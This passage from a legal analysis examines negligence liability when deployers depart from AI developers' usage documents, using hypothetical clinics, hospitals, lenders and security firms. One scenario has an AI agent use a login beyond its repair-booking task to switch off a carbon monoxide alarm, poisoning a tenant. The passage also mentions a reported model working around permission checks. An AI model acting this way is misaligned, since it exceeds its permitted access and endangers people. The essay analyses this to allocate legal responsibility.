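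Wong and colleagues (2021) showed why a vendor's own figures are not enough. They tested a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The health-records company Epic had supplied the tool to hundreds of American hospitals. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, but the researchers measured 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. If a hospital had run this study and kept relying on the tool, the results would have been excellent evidence for patients who sued it.

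The size of a test matters too. Suppose the clinic network tries its model on 300 messages describing emergencies, and the model recognises them all. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3 divided by 300, or 1%. If one message in 200 is an emergency and the network receives a hundred messages a night, collecting 300 emergencies would take 600 nights. At Anthropic's recent pace, the model would change about eight times in that time. The network would do better to take past emergencies from its clinics' records and repeat the test with each new model.

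Banks have similar guidance for their statistical models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises a bank that extends a model beyond its original purpose to consider further analysis of the new use and review its existing controls. It also recommends "effective challenge", which is criticism from objective experts with enough influence to get changes made. The guidance is not enforceable and excludes generative AI, so it would not bind a lender that used a chatbot. But a jury could reasonably apply the same criteria to any deployer's test and ask, for example, whether the manager who wanted to save a nurse's salary also judged the results.

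The deployer should also have written down its reasons before anyone was hurt. Federal agencies already do something like this for AI that seriously affects people's rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a required safeguard, but only after a written assessment of the particular system and its setting.

### The clinic network that dropped its nurse

The network that took its nurse off the night shift meets every condition of the draft. The review rule was specific, the network had accepted it, and the patient suffered the kind of harm a reviewer might have prevented. Nobody had marketed the model for use without review.

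The network's only rebuttal evidence is the nurse's approval rate and the complaints about waiting. The complaints are irrelevant to safety. A high approval rate might mean that the drafts were good or that the nurse was hardly reading them, and the network never checked which. Under the presumption, a judge should therefore tell the jury to find a breach.

Automatic breach gives the same result here, but it would do so even if the network had run a careful trial. The evidence rule would require the patient to find an expert on a practice so new that few experts exist. The presumption is the best of the three. A reasonable judge could disagree about what the approval rate shows, because a nurse approving nearly every draft for months is at least some evidence that the model worked well. The patient could still win then, but she would have to persuade the jury without the presumption.

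### The hospital that tested first

A children's hospital wants a model to read discharge notes and flag patients who need a follow-up call. The model's card restricts it to adults' records. The hospital decides in advance what error rate it will accept. Two paediatricians then judge 2,000 old notes without seeing the model's answers. The model misses about as many patients as the hospital's existing manual check, and the hospital starts using it, with monthly spot checks. Later the model fails to flag a boy with a worsening infection, and he suffers lasting harm.

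The card's limit is specific, so the presumption arises, but the study rebuts it. The boy's family can still try to prove that the study was flawed or the spot checks too rare. Under automatic breach, the hospital would be in breach regardless of the study. If the model had clearly outperformed the manual check, the hospital might have argued that obeying the card was more dangerous, but the two performed equally well, so it has no excuse. Finding a breach here is a poor result, particularly since Eguale's study of medicines found that off-label use with strong evidence was about as safe as on-label use.

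The evidence rule works nearly as well, since the jury would hear about both the card and the study. The presumption has a small advantage because it gives the next hospital a stronger reason to test before it departs from a card.

Small hospitals might object that only large ones can afford such tests. Palmieri and colleagues cite research in which 61% of hospitals using AI had tested its accuracy locally, but only 44% had used their own data to check for bias. They add that nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and suggest that courts may take limited resources into account. The objection is fair for testing in general, but less persuasive when a developer has expressly excluded a use, because a hospital that cannot test that use can decline to adopt it.

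### The lender and the unlisted language

A lender uses a model to summarise messages from borrowers who have fallen behind on payments, but has never tested it in Hausa, a West African language. A borrower writes in Hausa that she has been ill and wants to postpone two payments. The model summarises her message as a refusal to pay. A loan officer who reads only the summary has her car repossessed, and she loses her job because she cannot get to work.

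She may have no negligence claim, because American courts often reject such claims when the loss is purely financial. If her state allows the claim, the result under the draft could depend on whose model the lender used.

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists scores in fifteen languages on a broad test of knowledge, as percentages of each model's English score. Hausa is not on the list. In Yoruba, another West African language, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 98.5% and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 87.0%. Anthropic describes Claude as capable in many languages beyond those it tested, so Hausa's absence from the list does not set a limit or raise a presumption.

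By contrast, Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025) lists twelve supported languages and calls the use of others "out-of-scope". Hausa is not among them, so the presumption would probably arise. This is not certain, because Meta also lets developers adapt the model to other languages if they do so safely. Cohere's *Command R and Command R+ Model Card*, for an older family of models, falls between the two. It lists 23 supported languages, 13 of them less rigorously evaluated, and clearly warns that output in any others is "unlikely to be reliable", but it gives no instruction against using them.

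If the lender used Claude, the evidence rule gives the better result, and the draft leaves the borrower in the same position. An expert could testify that a careful lender would have tried the model in Hausa or had a Hausa speaker check the summary. Automatic breach would have no effect unless silence counted as a departure, in which case a lender could be in breach for every language the developer had not listed and might stop accepting messages in them.

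The borrower's lawyer has one good reply, which is that Anthropic advises customers to test any language relevant to their use and the lender tested nothing. A court could treat that advice as a specific precaution. But Anthropic does not say what test would be enough, and the advice appears on a technical help page that the lender may never have seen, so the case for a presumption is weak.

### The use that the sales staff recommended

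A developer's usage policy forbids facial recognition, but the developer's sales staff show a security firm how the model could match visitors to a shopping centre with photos of banned shoplifters, and the firm buys it for that purpose. The model wrongly matches an innocent man with one of the photos, and guards break his wrist while detaining him.

Under the draft, the sales demonstration prevents the presumption, but the jury can still consider the ban. The evidence rule gives the same result. Automatic breach would be worse, because the developer could cite the firm's breach when the jury divided the fault, even though the developer's own staff had encouraged it. The firm's contract may say that the firm did not rely on anything the sales staff told it. That clause may limit what the firm can recover from the developer, but it should not stop a jury from considering the demonstration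 when deciding whether the firm was careless.

A written change to the policy would be different from a sales pitch. If a developer had lifted the ban in its contract with the firm, the ban would not have applied to that firm. Anthropic, for example, can agree on tailored restrictions with some government customers.

The draft is hard on the injured man, who loses the presumption because of a sales pitch he never heard. A court could instead keep the presumption against the firm and bar the developer from using it to reduce its own share of the fault, which seems fairer to the man. But this would treat a firm that the developer had misled like one that ignored the ban on its own initiative. Still, the firm had read, or could have read, a flat prohibition, and it could have asked the developer for a written explanation of the contradiction.

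### The agent that switched off an alarm

A property manager tells an AI agent (a model that uses other software to do multi-step jobs) to clear a backlog of repair requests, a use the developer's documents allow. One building's carbon monoxide alarm keeps generating requests. The agent discovers that its login also opens the building's control system, and it switches the alarm off. A faulty boiler later poisons a tenant.

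Anthropic allows its models to disarm an alarm without human approval only if a qualified person can watch the equipment and stop it at any time. Suppose the developer here has the same rule, and nobody was watching. The rule is specific and addresses this kind of harm. Anthropic also makes customers responsible for making sure their agents follow its policy. That clause assigns responsibility but doesn't describe a precaution, so the tenant would need the alarm rule to raise the presumption.

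The property manager could rebut the presumption with evidence that it had given the agent a login limited to repair bookings or required a person to approve anything else, but it had done neither. The presumption works better than the evidence rule here because the tenant has no access to the login settings or the agent's logs. The excuse for reasonable care in trying to comply makes automatic breach less harsh, since a manager that had restricted the agent properly could use it.

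It is hard to say whether the manager departed from anything. It set a permitted job and the model did something else, which is a reason to hold the developer responsible rather than presume the manager was at fault. But the manager also chose what the agent could reach, and booking repairs doesn't require a login that controls safety equipment. Anthropic's September system card reported rare cases of a model working around broken permission checks. If the agent used a model like that, the same disclosure would support both a claim that the model was defective and a claim that the manager should have limited its access.

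| Deployment | Evidence rule | Presumption | Automatic breach | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic network without a reviewer | Patient needs other proof, probably an expert | Arises; weak rebuttal | Breach | Presumption |
| Hospital with a sound study | Jury weighs card and study | Arises; study rebuts it | Breach despite the study | Presumption, narrowly |
| Lender, language not mentioned | Jury may consider the lack of testing | Does not arise from silence | No effect, or a breach for every unlisted language | Evidence rule; the draft falls back on it |
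| Security firm sold a forbidden use | Jury weighs ban and sales pitch | Does not arise | Breach, which helps the developer | Evidence rule; the draft falls back on it |
| Agent that disarmed an alarm | Tenant needs proof about access controls | Arises; no safeguards to rebut it | Breach, unless the manager took care to prevent it | Presumption |

### Following the documents when the deployer knew better

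Now suppose the clinic network keeps its nurse and follows every instruction. Its records show that the model has attributed black stools to indigestion eleven times and the nurse corrected nine of those replies. The managers know this and change nothing. The next time the model makes this error, the nurse misses it and a patient is badly hurt.

Complying with the developer's documents should not protect the network from liability. A reasonable clinic would act on what it knew, perhaps by sending every message about black stools straight to an on-call doctor. The reason to defer to a developer is that it knows the model's limits better than its customers do, which isn't true of a limit that the customer found and the developer missed.

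Courts already treat statutes this way. According to *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*, they regard legislative and regulatory safety standards as minimum levels of care, so violating one is negligence per se, but complying with one is only evidence of reasonable care. Critics have asked for compliance to carry more weight, but the drafters of the Restatement on product liability declined. It would be odd to give a supplier's terms a protective effect that safety regulations lack. But the comparison rests more on court practice than on agreed theory. *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (Geistfeld, 2014) notes that many scholars consider the rules on violating and complying with statutes a muddle.

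A document can list only sensible precautions and still be incomplete, so following it does little to protect a deployer. Deployers may think this unfair, since violating the document can count heavily against them. Compliance should count for more when the deployer had no reason to suspect a problem. A small hospital that followed all the instructions, watched for errors and found none has good evidence of reasonable care and will often win without any special rule.

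A legislature could go further and presume that a compliant deployer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved that the deployer knew, or should have known, of the danger. That would give businesses more certainty, but it would also give them a reason to prefer developers whose documents require less. A clinic network, for example, could get the same protection by following one developer's three instructions as by following another's thirty.
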